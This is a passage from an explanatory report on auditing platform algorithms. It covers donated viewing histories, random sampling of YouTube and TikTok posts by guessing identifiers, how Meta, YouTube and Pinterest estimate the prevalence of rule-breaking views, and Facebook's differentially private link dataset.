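| CSS-Recens, members who often answered surveys | Not stated | 3.6% |
| CSS-Recens, members who rarely did | Not stated | 0.4% |

The 38% is unusually high because everyone in that study had already let researchers install tracking software on a device and agreed to an extra task before learning what it was. Keeping donors is also difficult. Of the 49 people who gave Wedel and Ohme their TikTok data in 2024, only eight did so again in early 2025.

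The response rates don't support, as a general rule, one researcher's claim to AlgorithmWatch that donated data are preferable because browser extensions attract only people who are keen on auditing. About one in eight participants in the X study by Gauthier and colleagues ran the extension, a higher share than in either TikTok study in the table, although payments and recruitment differed.

Donors can be unrepresentative. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but more than half of their donors lived in Africa, possibly because the payment was worth more there. Nine in ten donors were 34 or younger. In the German Facebook study, women were seven percentage points less willing to donate than men. Many donation tools also let people delete entries before sending the file, and Wedel and Ohme found that using this option made the data significantly less complete.

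Weighting can correct for known differences between donors and users. Suppose 80 of 100 donors are under 25, but only 40% of the platform's users are. Dieting videos make up 2% of the younger donors' feeds and 0.5% of the older donors'. The unweighted average is 1.7%. To match the platform's users, the auditor counts each younger donor as half a person and each older donor as three, which gives 1.1%. The price is lower precision, because the estimate now relies heavily on 20 people:

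effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 200 = 50

The 100 donors therefore provide about as much information as 50 people chosen at random.

Weighting by age works only if donors' feeds are similar to those of non-donors of the same age. Suppose young people with many dieting videos in their feeds are too embarrassed to donate. If only 7% of young users are willing to donate, and dieting videos make up 4% of the feeds of the other 93%, the true average is 3.9% for young users and about 1.8% for all users. The weighted estimate of 1.1% is then further from the truth than the unweighted 1.7%, and researchers could not tell this from the donated files.

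A survey of non-donors can help show how they differ from donors. Keusch and colleagues found that the two groups used Facebook about equally often, but they may not have seen the same things. An auditor could ask both groups how often they see dieting videos and weight the donated data by their answers, provided people remember what they saw and report it honestly. Weighting cannot make up for the lack of teenagers in the TikTok studies above, which recruited adults. Some teenagers do donate data, though. Keusch and colleagues cite a study by van Driel and colleagues in which 102 of 388 Dutch adolescents donated Instagram files.

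### What a disclosure rule would have to require

The right of access applies to data a company already holds, and does not oblige it to record anything new. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, notes that current laws give people and researchers rights to data but stop short of specifying the technical details. The DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, but a general description is not a record of what one person saw. For histories to serve as audit evidence, a law would have to say which events platforms must log:

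| Required record | In TikTok's file now | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every item displayed, with its position | Videos in viewing order | Shows what people ignored and how prominent it was |
| Time on screen | Start time only | Separates viewing from skipping without guesswork |
| Source, such as main feed, search or a friend's link | Missing | Separates recommendations from users' own choices |
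| Whether it was an advertisement | Missing | Separates paid from unpaid promotion |
| Main reason for selection | Missing | Allows checks on profiling |
| Creator and description | Link only | Keeps evidence about deleted items |

Hase and colleagues recommend several of these changes, including information on whether the platform recommended an item and access to the feeds people saw. They also propose that platforms use the same field names for everyone, document how they measure each field and announce format changes 30 days in advance. Advance notice would have helped Wedel and Ohme, whose program could no longer read an unknown number of donations after Facebook changed the structure of its files during their study.

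The rule would also need to set a minimum length of history. If the file covers only three months, a user who requests it in March has no record of an election the previous November. A year would cover most campaigns and allow comparisons between seasons. Everyone would have to receive the same length of history, because otherwise some donors' files would start later than others, and the change in who is included could look like a trend.

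The files need an independent check for completeness, because neither donors nor researchers can see what a platform has left out. Yang and colleagues note that Meta once had to admit it had given academics incomplete data. Regulators could require a larger version of the test by Karnam and colleagues that covers phones as well as desktop computers and includes videos skipped after a second. The auditor would request the files without telling the platform which accounts belonged to the test, then publish the share of events that were missing.

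Even if the files were better, users would still have to download and upload them. Hase and colleagues therefore propose letting users authorise researchers once, after which the platform would send the chosen data directly to the researchers. Article 6(9) of the DMA already provides for much of this, but it concerns data that users provide or generate. It might not cover a list of videos that YouTube displayed and the user ignored, unless lawmakers or courts decide otherwise.

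### Privacy and cost

A viewing history can reveal a person's illness, sexuality or politics, and adding the reasons for each recommendation would make it more revealing. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, argues that the draft guidelines on the DMA and GDPR give less weight to the risks of portability than to those of sharing search data. The concern is justified, since anyone who gets into a user's account could download the history, and a dishonest company could pose as a research project. Stronger identity checks reduce these risks but discourage privacy-conscious people from donating, which makes the sample less representative.

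Processing the file on the donor's device, as existing tools do, keeps private messages and other people's details away from researchers. Letting users request only their viewing history would also reduce the damage from a leak. A longer retention period is harder to reconcile with the GDPR, which bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. As a compromise, companies could keep three months of history by default and a full year for users who ask for it. Creators also have an interest in privacy, so the log could keep a short description or topic label of a deleted video instead of the video itself.

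The main expenses would probably be designing the system, securing it and answering requests, which is a reason to apply the rule only to the largest platforms. Storage would cost less. At 200 bytes per record, a year of viewing by an average user in the study by Masood and colleagues would take up about 24 megabytes, roughly as much as a few minutes of video. Logging every thumbnail on a YouTube page would multiply that figure, but the records would still be small.

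The most difficult requirement is recording why an algorithm chose an item. A ranking model combines many signals, and a full list of them would be hard to interpret and might expose trade secrets. A narrower requirement would be to record which part of the system supplied the item. X's code, for example, already separates posts from followed accounts from other posts. An auditor could use this record to measure how much of a person's feed came from accounts they did not follow, although it would not explain the ranking.

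## Random samples of all posts on YouTube and TikTok

Donated histories, browser extensions and test accounts record only posts that a platform has chosen to show someone. To find out which posts it did not choose, an auditor needs a random sample of all posts, with their view counts. YouTube and TikTok offer no reliable way to draw such a sample, so researchers find posts by guessing their web addresses.

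### Why searching does not give a random sample

Search engines tend to favour popular posts. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues warn in *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026) that a platform may return only results that it has vetted or that have passed some threshold of popularity. Following recommendations also favours popular posts. According to Zuckerman's *How big is YouTube?* (2023), YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, while the median video has 39.

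A search also gives the auditor a count without a total to compare it with, which Zuckerman calls the denominator problem. His example is a report by the campaign group Avaaz, which found 3.8 billion views of COVID misinformation on Facebook in a year. If each of Facebook's 3 billion users sees 100 items a day, those views are about one in 29,000 of the total.

TikTok's research API, which lets approved researchers query its data, has a setting for random results, but it does not work as the name suggests. For *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales tried to collect just over a million random videos from 2018 to 2023. They received 577,517, more than 55% of which were posted on Saturdays. The researchers blame a fault in the API, since nothing suggests that users post so much more on Saturdays. *WhichTok?* (2026) reports a different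 problem. A random request for February's videos with the hashtag #fyp returned 88 videos and then stopped, while the same request without the random setting returned more than 1,000.

### Guessing identifiers

The address of every YouTube video ends in an 11-character identifier. For *Dialing for Videos* (2023), McGrady, Zheng, Zuckerman and colleagues had computers try random identifiers and keep those that led to a public video, much as pollsters dial random telephone numbers. Because the guesses are random, popular videos are no more likely to be picked than obscure ones.

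The success rate also gives an estimate of how many videos there are:

number of videos ≈ possible identifiers × (videos found / identifiers tried)

YouTube has 2^64 possible video identifiers, about 18.4 quintillion. In Zuckerman's round figures, the team found one video for every 1.6 billion identifiers it tried, which would mean about 11.5 billion videos. The team's published estimate for the end of 2022 was about 10 billion.

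Each search could test some 32,000 identifiers, partly because YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization. Even so, a university computing cluster took months to find about 10,000 videos. The team then used this sample to check a quicker method from 2011, which finds only videos with a hyphen in the identifier. The two methods gave similar results, and the quicker one needs only a few hours.

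In 2025, YouTube provided a rough check on the totals when it announced that it had "over 20 billion uploaded videos". *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that the researchers ran their estimate again the next day and got 19.4 billion. YouTube's figure may include private or deleted videos, but a method that missed a large part of the site would not have come so close.

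TikTok's identifiers contain the second at which the user posted the video, so an auditor can choose a period and try every identifier that could belong to it, instead of guessing across the platform's whole history. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, collected more than 99% of the posts from one full hour this way, plus those from one minute of every hour in a day. A single hour falls in the evening in some countries and the middle of the night in others, but the 24 separate minutes include every hour of the day in each country. Multiplying the number of posts from those minutes by 60 gives an estimate of the day's total.

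Steel and colleagues estimate that users produced 269 million posts that day. Their estimate in the 2025 version of the paper was 117 million, and the abstract of the final version does not explain the change. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because 24 minutes of TikTok contain millions of posts. The earlier search may have left out some of the patterns that TikTok's identifiers follow. It would then have missed every post with those patterns, and the results would not have shown the gap. Any claim of near-complete coverage carries the same risk.

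*Political supply on TikTok* (Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for a much longer period. TikTok's format allows 4.3 billion identifiers per second, but the researchers narrowed these to about 400,000 and tried them all. They collected 3.6 billion American posts from October 2024 to October 2025, and their coverage settled at about 85%.

### Share of posts and share of views

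A random sample of posts measures what people publish, which can differ from what they see. Steel and colleagues found that 18% of TikTok videos feature children and at least 0.5% of posts contain AI-generated material. Those AI-generated posts could make up 5% of what users watch if they are unusually popular, or almost nothing if hardly anyone sees them. To find out, an auditor compares a category's share of views with its share of posts.

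Guinaudeau and colleagues found that political content made up about 1% of the American posts and 3% of consumption, so its share of views was about three times its share of posts. Because both percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 7.

The ratio also depends on who decides what is political. The researchers used labels that TikTok attaches to videos, including "Social News", "Social Issues" and "Street Interviews & Social Experiments", which they call imperfect but good enough. If TikTok labels popular videos more thoroughly than obscure ones, the count of political posts will be too low while the count of political views stays nearly right, making the ratio too high. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that uploaders put just under 13% of videos in the gaming category, but researchers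 who watched a subsample classed nearly 30% as being about video games. With the same views in the numerator, those two definitions would give ratios that differ by more than a factor of two.

Even an exact ratio of three would not show that TikTok's algorithm favours politics, because a total view count combines the effects of several factors. Viewers may finish political videos more often, and an algorithm that promotes whatever people finish would then spread those videos further, even if it did not take their subject into account. Political videos may also come from accounts with more followers, or get more views from searches and shared links.

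Many uploaders are not trying to reach the public. In their random YouTube videos, Zuckerman and McGrady found homework assignments, family birthdays, classified ads and recordings of condo board meetings, which only need to reach the residents who were absent. Such videos count as posts but get hardly any views, so they make almost every kind of public content look promoted when its share of views is compared with its share of posts.

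A random sample of 1,000 posts might contain 600 home videos with practically no views and 400 videos meant for the public, ten of them political. If each of those 400 gets the same number of views, politics makes up 1% of posts but 2.5% of views, even though the algorithm has treated all the videos meant for the public alike. An auditor could remove this effect by comparing political videos only with others meant for the public, but would first have to work out whether each uploader wanted an audience.

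Comparing two kinds of political video avoids part of the problem, since both are usually meant for the public. TikTok doesn't label videos as left or right, so Guinaudeau and colleagues estimated each video's position from its comments, assuming that people comment more on videos close to their own views. They found that moderate videos did best, with "no clear algorithmic/demand bias" towards either side. But people also comment on videos they dislike, so a partisan video that becomes popular may attract opponents whose comments make it look more moderate than it is.

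The algorithm could also be biased even if views show no clear bias. If it favoured Republican videos while users preferred Democratic ones, the two effects could cancel out. The finding is therefore compatible with the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose test accounts received more Republican-leaning recommendations in 2024. Those accounts followed a fixed script, so users' changing tastes did not affect the comparison. Guinaudeau and colleagues instead measured the combined effect of the algorithm and real people's tastes.

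### The few posts with most of the views

On YouTube, videos with at least 10,000 views make up less than 4% of uploads but account for nearly 94% of views, according to an article by McGrady excerpted in beSpacific's *What We Discovered on 'Deep YouTube'*. In the original sample of about 10,000 videos, sixteen had more than half of the views. Another random sample would contain different top videos, and its total view count could be very different.

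An invented platform shows how badly this can go wrong. It has 10 million posts. Ten are hits with 100 million views each, and all the others have 100 views each, so the hits account for half of the 2 billion views. One of the hits is political, as are 1% of the other posts. Politics therefore makes up 1% of posts and 5.5% of views. An auditor draws 10,000 posts at random:

| Hits in the sample | Chance | Estimated total views | Estimated political share of views |
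|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 billion | 1% |
| One, not political | 0.9% | 101 billion | 0.01% |
| One, political | 0.1% | 101 billion | 99% |
| True figures | | 2 billion | 5.5% |

The auditor will almost certainly conclude that political posts get exactly as many views as the number of such posts would predict, when they really get five and a half times as many. The usual margin of error won't reveal the mistake, because every post in a sample without a hit has 100 views, which makes the calculated margin for the average zero. Over many samples, the estimates of total views would average 2 billion, but an auditor normally has only one sample.

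The estimated share of posts that are political is much more reliable. About 100 of the 10,000 sampled posts will be political, and in 95% of samples the estimate will fall between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The median number of views is also stable, but it is a poor measure of what users watch because it describes a typical post, which few people see.

Real samples are nearly as lopsided. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew 246,381 random YouTube videos and compared those in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. The Hindi videos averaged 10,763 views and the English ones 7,644, although the medians were almost the same, at 37 and 38. The top 0.1% of the Hindi videos, about 17 videos, had 79% of the Hindi views. Without the top 0.1% in each language, the Hindi average falls to about 2,300 and the English one to about 3,500, which reverses their order. The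 higher Hindi average is therefore not good evidence that Hindi videos attract more views.

A larger sample helps only if it is large enough to catch most of the hits. On the invented platform, a sample of a million posts would have a 35% chance of missing all ten. With 85% coverage, like that of Guinaudeau and colleagues, the auditor would expect to find eight or nine, and the standard error of total views would be about 7%, but there would still be a 15% chance of missing the one political hit. If the platform published a complete list of its most-viewed posts, the auditor could count them exactly and use the sample for the rest. Sampling impressions instead of posts also solves the problem, but requires the platform's log.

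Another advantage of near-complete collections is that they include items shown to few people. A panel of 1,000 users would probably miss a video that reached 20,000 of a platform's 100 million users, but a collection with 85% coverage has an 85% chance of containing it if the gaps are random. By contrast, a random sample of 10,000 videos from 10 billion has a one-in-a-million chance of containing any particular video, however popular it is. An auditor with a near-complete collection must still find the video among billions of others.

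### What a public view counter leaves out

These audits rely on the view counts that platforms display, which outsiders cannot check. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit that found differences between the counts in TikTok's research API and those on its website. An auditor who combines the two sources could mistake such differences for differences in popularity.

A view counter gives one total for the life of a post. It does not show whether views came from recommendations or searches, or which countries the viewers were in. The 3% for politics therefore describes views of American posts by people in any country, and leaves out Americans' views of foreign posts.

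A random YouTube sample also mixes videos from the site's first years with last week's. Old videos have collected their views under many versions of the algorithm, so an auditor cannot tell from the totals what YouTube promotes now. TikTok posts from a single hour are easier to compare because they are all the same age, but an auditor who reads the view counts after a day will miss later views. If news videos get most of their views on the first day and people keep watching cooking videos for months, the early reading will exaggerate the share of views that go to news. Reading the counts several times would show whether the shares have settled.

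Guessing identifiers finds only posts that are public when the auditor looks. The YouTube samples exclude private videos and unlisted ones, which people can open only with a link. This method also misses posts that users or moderators have already deleted, so its samples, like donated histories, can understate how much harmful content people saw.

### TubeStats and TokStats

TubeStats, the public dashboard for the YouTube samples, shows estimates of the number of videos and charts of their views, length and language. Visitors can enter a number of views to see how it ranks. A video with 150 views is in the 68th percentile, meaning it has more views than about two thirds of all YouTube videos. Someone whose keyword search returned only videos with more than 1,000 views can therefore tell that the search favoured popular ones.

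Researchers also use the sampling method in other audits. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of emotional content in which test accounts on YouTube started from either videos on a chosen topic or a random set of videos. The random set served as the control because no search engine had selected those videos.

Zheng and colleagues planned to open a similar dashboard for TikTok, called TokStats, by September 2026. They pick random seconds from TikTok's whole history and try tens of thousands of identifiers for each one. A TikTok sample takes months to collect, so TokStats will be updated less often than the YouTube dashboard.

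Neither company has documented its identifiers for this purpose, and either could stop the sampling by changing their format or a search function. YouTube has already made sampling harder by blocking computers that send too many automated requests. Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking partly to companies that copy videos to train AI models. Changes in how YouTube delivers video have also repeatedly broken the software the team uses to download sound and video details. The researchers say these problems have interrupted their regular sampling and that they are looking for ways around them. If they change their method, they will have to check that any shift in the results reflects a change on YouTube and not the new method.

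Privacy limits what the team can publish. Someone who uploads a birthday video for a few relatives may not expect strangers to find it, even if it is public. The team therefore plans to release a public version of each dataset, without titles, descriptions, names or identifiers, and a full version for researchers who apply and accept privacy rules. An auditor could use the public version to compare shares of posts and views for YouTube's own broad categories, such as gaming, but would need the full version to study a topic such as extreme dieting.

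## Random samples of impressions: how platforms estimate harmful views

Outside researchers can randomly sample posts, but Meta and YouTube can sample impressions from their own logs. They do this to estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules. Meta calls the result prevalence, and YouTube calls its version the violative view rate.

### From a random impression to a percentage

Meta draws a sample of views on Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers decide whether each item breaks a particular rule, such as the ban on nudity. At least two people review every item, and a third decides if they disagree, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). Meta then divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated total. YouTube produces a single figure for nearly all its rules together, but it leaves out spam and livestreams, according to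 its help pages.

Counting views gives popular items more weight. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Meta argued that hate speech with a million views in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech with ten views in half an hour. Suppose a small platform has 10,000 posts and 50 million impressions. A hundred posts break the rules, of which 99 have ten impressions each and one has 100,000. Violations make up 1% of posts and 0.2% of impressions (their prevalence). If moderators had removed the popular post after its first ten impressions, prevalence would have been only 0.002%, but violations would still have made up 1% of posts.

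Platforms also publish the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this share was 95.9% in the last quarter of 2021. It leaves out content that neither the company nor its users caught, which is why Meta called prevalence its most important metric in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021).

### How many impressions to label

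If reviewers label n random impressions and find x violations, the estimated prevalence is x / n. When the true prevalence is p, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of impressions to label:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence, a platform needs to label a random sample of about 96,000 impressions (3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002²). A sample of that size will contain about 96 violations on average, and between 77 and 115 in 95% of cases. The required sample size barely depends on the size of the platform. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, about 384,000. Measuring a category ten times rarer with the same 20% relative precision takes about 960,000 labels.

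For the rarest categories, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%" for terrorist propaganda on Facebook at the end of 2021. Finding no violations in a sample of 6,000 impressions would support that limit, because that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring if prevalence were 0.05%.

### Stratified sampling

Platforms can reduce the number of labels by looking harder where violations are likely. YouTube's software gives most videos a risk score, and the company divides views into four risk bands, plus a fifth group for videos without a score. Reviewers label a random sample from each group, called a stratum. The estimate weights each stratum's result by its share of all views:

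estimated prevalence = Σ (stratum's share of views × violation rate in its sample)

Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, tested this design on an invented population with 4,000 labels a day. The last column below follows from his figures:

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views labelled | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
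| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| All views | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 views would contain only eight violations on average. Stratifying cuts the standard deviation of the daily estimate from 0.071 to 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 6,800 labels to be as precise. If the scores separated risky from harmless views equally well at a prevalence of 0.1%, the number of labels needed would fall from 96,000 to about 56,000.

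The scores do not have to be accurate for the estimate to be right on average. A harmful video with a low score can still be selected, but it makes the estimate less stable. Each violation found in the lowest-risk stratum adds 0.038 points to that day's estimate, nearly a fifth of the true rate. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter reduces this variation and gives a margin of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.01 that YouTube published for early 2021.

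Pinterest uses a related method without strata. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company makes an item's chance of selection depend on both its views and its risk score, then corrects for that chance:

estimated prevalence = Σ (views × label / chance) / Σ (views / chance)

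The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For three of Pinterest's policies, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Precision improves by a smaller factor. In Barnett's example, tripling the number of violations reduced the number of labels needed by only about 40%.

### Mistakes in the labels

A larger sample does not correct reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and reviewers recognise 90% of violations but wrongly flag one harmless item in 1,000. In 96,000 impressions, they will correctly flag about 86 and wrongly flag another 96. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. If they wrongly flag one harmless item in 100, the measured prevalence rises to 1.09%. False alarms have such a large effect because harmless impressions outnumber violations by 999 to one.

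If the error rates are known, a standard formula removes the bias:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The formula for correcting reviewer error uses r, the share of violations that reviewers recognise, and f, the share of harmless items they wrongly flag. But an auditor who believes f is 0.05% when it is 0.1% will wrongly adjust a measured rate of 0.19% to 0.16%. To measure an f of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, experts would have to check about 96,000 harmless impressions. Dobi and colleagues include the formula as an option, but in practice Pinterest prefers to monitor the error rates.

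Meta's use of two reviewers and a tiebreaker reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. Reviewers who each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items would together wrongly flag only 0.03%. It doesn't help if they have all misunderstood the same rule. At the end of 2025, Instagram's prevalence of nudity appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked, which affected how they labelled the samples.

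AI models are taking over some of this labelling. Pinterest's model costs about 95% less per label than human review, and Dobi and colleagues report that it performs about as well as human reviewers on items already labelled by experts. Such a test can still reveal little about false alarms in a rare category unless it includes a very large number of harmless items. In March 2026 Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI in measuring prevalence.

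### Published figures and the rules behind them

In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta attributes the fall to language models that helped it enforce the rule. This was also the first report due to include AI-assisted measurement, so part of the fall could come from a change in labelling. Violent and graphic content rose to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

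According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's violative view rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. These ranges account for random sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes.

Each company measures violations of its own rules, so a change in the rules changes the result. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly, according to YouTube's log of changes. Conversely, a platform that permitted more hate speech could report less of it without changing what users see. Views of extreme dieting videos don't count as violations if the rules allow the videos, even if many teenagers see them.

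A worldwide average can also hide high prevalence in one country. If prevalence is 2% in a country with 1% of a platform's views and 0.03% in the rest of the world, the worldwide figure is 0.05%. Pinterest's system can break down one sample by country, so a method for producing such figures exists, although small countries would need extra labels.

When Meta described its method in 2022, its measurement also omitted some languages and parts of its apps, but covered more than 90% of views. If prevalence were 0.05% in the measured 90% of views and 0.5% in the other 10%, overall prevalence would be 0.095%, almost double the published figure.

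### When 0.05% means ten a day

In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019), Meta compared prevalence with the concentration of a pollutant in the air. But people who share a platform do not all breathe the same air. On a platform with 100 million users who each see 200 items a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means 10 million violating impressions a day. Here is what that could mean over 30 days:

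| | Spread at random | All shown to the same 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see any violations | 95 million | 1 million |
| Average number each of them sees | About 3 | 300 |
| Share of an affected user's feed | About 0.05% | 5% |

In the second case, a million people see ten violating items every day. The published prevalence would be the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, the platform has to count exposures per user. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety at technology companies, has proposed that platforms publish how many users had zero, one, two and so on up to five or more harmful exposures. Its *Metrics & Transparency* (2021) also recommends reporting the reach of harmful content over 7, 30 and 90 days. The categories would need to extend well beyond five, or someone with 300 exposures would be in the same group as someone with six.

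Prevalence figures can also seem to conflict with what users report. In a complaint against Meta, 33 US states contrasted its published figure for hate speech, 10 or 11 views in 10,000, with an internal survey. Social Media Today reports that 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users in the survey said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Users have a broader idea of hate speech, but the figures can both be true even without that difference. At that prevalence, someone who sees 200 items a day would come across about six hate speech posts a month. The states still have a point that a reader who sees only the prevalence figure could easily underestimate how many people encounter hate speech.

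### What outside reviewers tested

In 2018, Meta asked a group of academics to assess its metrics and gave them confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Meta, 2019). Meta promised a formal audit in August 2020 and hired the accounting firm EY in May 2021. It published the result in May 2022, according to *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020).

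EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls over them. Meta (2022) said these controls included restricting access to its systems, calculating each metric at least twice with separate programs, and investigating differences of more than 0.1%. EY concluded that the controls were suitably designed and that Meta had calculated the figures fairly, in all material respects, according to its stated criteria.

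EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules, the accuracy of reviewers' labels, or the appendix describing Meta's sampling method. If reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the samples, Meta could have passed the same examination with a prevalence figure half as high as it should have been. The audit is good evidence against arithmetic errors and invented totals, but label errors can change the estimate for a rare category by far more than 0.1%, the level at which Meta investigates a discrepancy.

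Google commissioned and paid for the review by Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After reading internal documents and interviewing staff, he found YouTube's sampling method sound, and his calculations support that conclusion. But he had no access to the underlying data or code, and did not evaluate the risk scores or the quality of reviewers' decisions. He still thought labelling errors were probably uncommon, because reviewers could consult colleagues and received regular feedback. With a true rate near 0.2%, however, even uncommon false alarms could distort the result. Barnett's conclusion also gives the violative view rate as about 0.01%, but his table gives it as 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

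### A public sample for outsiders to label

Outsiders could check the labels, and apply definitions of their own, if platforms published some of the impressions they draw. The Integrity Institute proposed in 2021 that each platform release a random sample of at least 10,000 impressions of public content every week. In an updated version, Allen (2023), in *Meaningful Platform Transparency*, suggested daily or weekly releases with about five columns:

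- a link to the item;
- the part of the app where the impression took place;
- the algorithms that helped to produce it;
- whether the viewer followed the creator;
- whether the viewer had followed the creator because of a recommendation.

He also considered adding the viewer's region and age range. An auditor could then estimate what share of dieting impressions came from recommendations, and whether teenagers saw more of them than adults did.

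A sample of 10,000 impressions gives a precise estimate for a common category. If news makes up 10% of views, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. For a category with a prevalence of 0.1%, the sample would contain about ten relevant impressions, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Ten weekly samples would bring the total to 100,000, enough for the precision calculated earlier, but they would still probably miss a particular item that few people saw.

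European researchers have built a substitute for random samples of impressions. For *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners collected about 2.6 million posts from six platforms, mostly through keyword searches on topics such as climate, migration and the war in Ukraine. They drew 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, giving posts with more views a higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. Misinformation made up about 20% of the sample on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on YouTube and 2% on LinkedIn, according to Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

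Those percentages apply to posts on the chosen topics, so they cannot be compared with Meta's share of all views. The keyword searches could also have missed misleading videos whose descriptions didn't contain the keywords. A platform's own sample would avoid both problems. The researchers asked for random samples of posts under the DSA, but only LinkedIn supplied one, as Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) explains.

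### Privacy, trust and cost

Impression records show what people looked at, which creates a privacy risk. Allen's version limits the risk by covering only public content and omitting names and account numbers. Region and age could still identify the viewer of a video that only a dozen people saw, so platforms could use broad categories or withhold those columns for items with very few viewers. Leaving out private groups and messages protects users, but the sample then cannot be used to measure harm there.

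The platform would also draw the sample itself, and might leave out embarrassing items or remove violations before publishing it. Outsiders could partly check this by comparing the sample with public view counts. An item with 0.05% of all impressions of public content should appear about five times in a sample of 10,000 impressions, and its absence from several samples would be suspicious. Outsiders could also compare the sample with the feeds of a panel of users. For obscure items, an auditor would have to inspect the program that selects the sample. Accountants are better suited to this task than to judging hate speech, since it concerns the handling of data. The auditor would need the kind of record Pinterest already keeps, which includes the identifiers and sampling weights of the items it draws each day.

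Drawing a random sample of impressions should cost little for companies that already draw one for their own reports. Allen argues that platforms already provide versions of the data he proposes, and cites Facebook's list of widely viewed content and Twitter's stream of sampled posts. These show that publishing such data is practical, but they can't replace a random sample of impressions because neither is one.

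The researchers who label the items would bear most of the expense. If two people each spent 30 seconds on each of 96,000 impressions, they would need 1,600 hours in total. Based on Pinterest's figures for an item with one image, an AI model would need about 340 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. That would cost about $340 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Researchers would still have to pay experts to check the model's labels, and for a rare category those checks could cost far more than the labelling.

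## Total views for each item: what has been released and what has been refused

A random sample of impressions can show how common a type of content is, but an auditor who wants to know how far one item spread needs that item's total views. Facebook has given academics audience figures for about 38 million links, its parent company Meta publishes short lists of its most-viewed content, and X shows a view count on each post. When campaigners asked five companies for longer lists, all five refused.

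### Facebook's link data set

In April 2018, Facebook agreed with a group of academics and foundations to release data for research on social media and democracy. The main result was a data set of web addresses that people had shared publicly. Facebook (2020) opened an expanded version to approved researchers in February 2020. It shows how many people saw, clicked and shared each link, by country, month, age group and gender. For American users, it also breaks these counts down by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they were connected to. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* gives the size of the data set as more than 10 trillion values.

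The "views" column counts the users who saw a post containing the link, according to Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, so it measures reach rather than impressions.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used the data to follow American news audiences from 2017 to 2020. Between about 20% and 30% of clicks on popular news sites went to low-quality ones, and this share changed abruptly around two updates to Facebook's ranking, in early 2018 and early 2020. The second update coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could also explain the change. The researchers could not separate the algorithm's effect from the influence of users' friends, because the data set does not show why a link appeared in someone's feed.

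### How the noise works

Facebook added a random number to each count so that nobody could work out from the data what a particular user had done. The method is called differential privacy. In its standard form, it limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including a person's data can make no result more than about 10.5% more likely. Facebook used a related definition that protects single actions, such as one user's view of one link, rather than a user's whole record. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) call this a "principled compromise" in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. They report that Facebook chose enough noise to strongly protect the whole record of 99% of users, because those users had taken relatively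 few actions.

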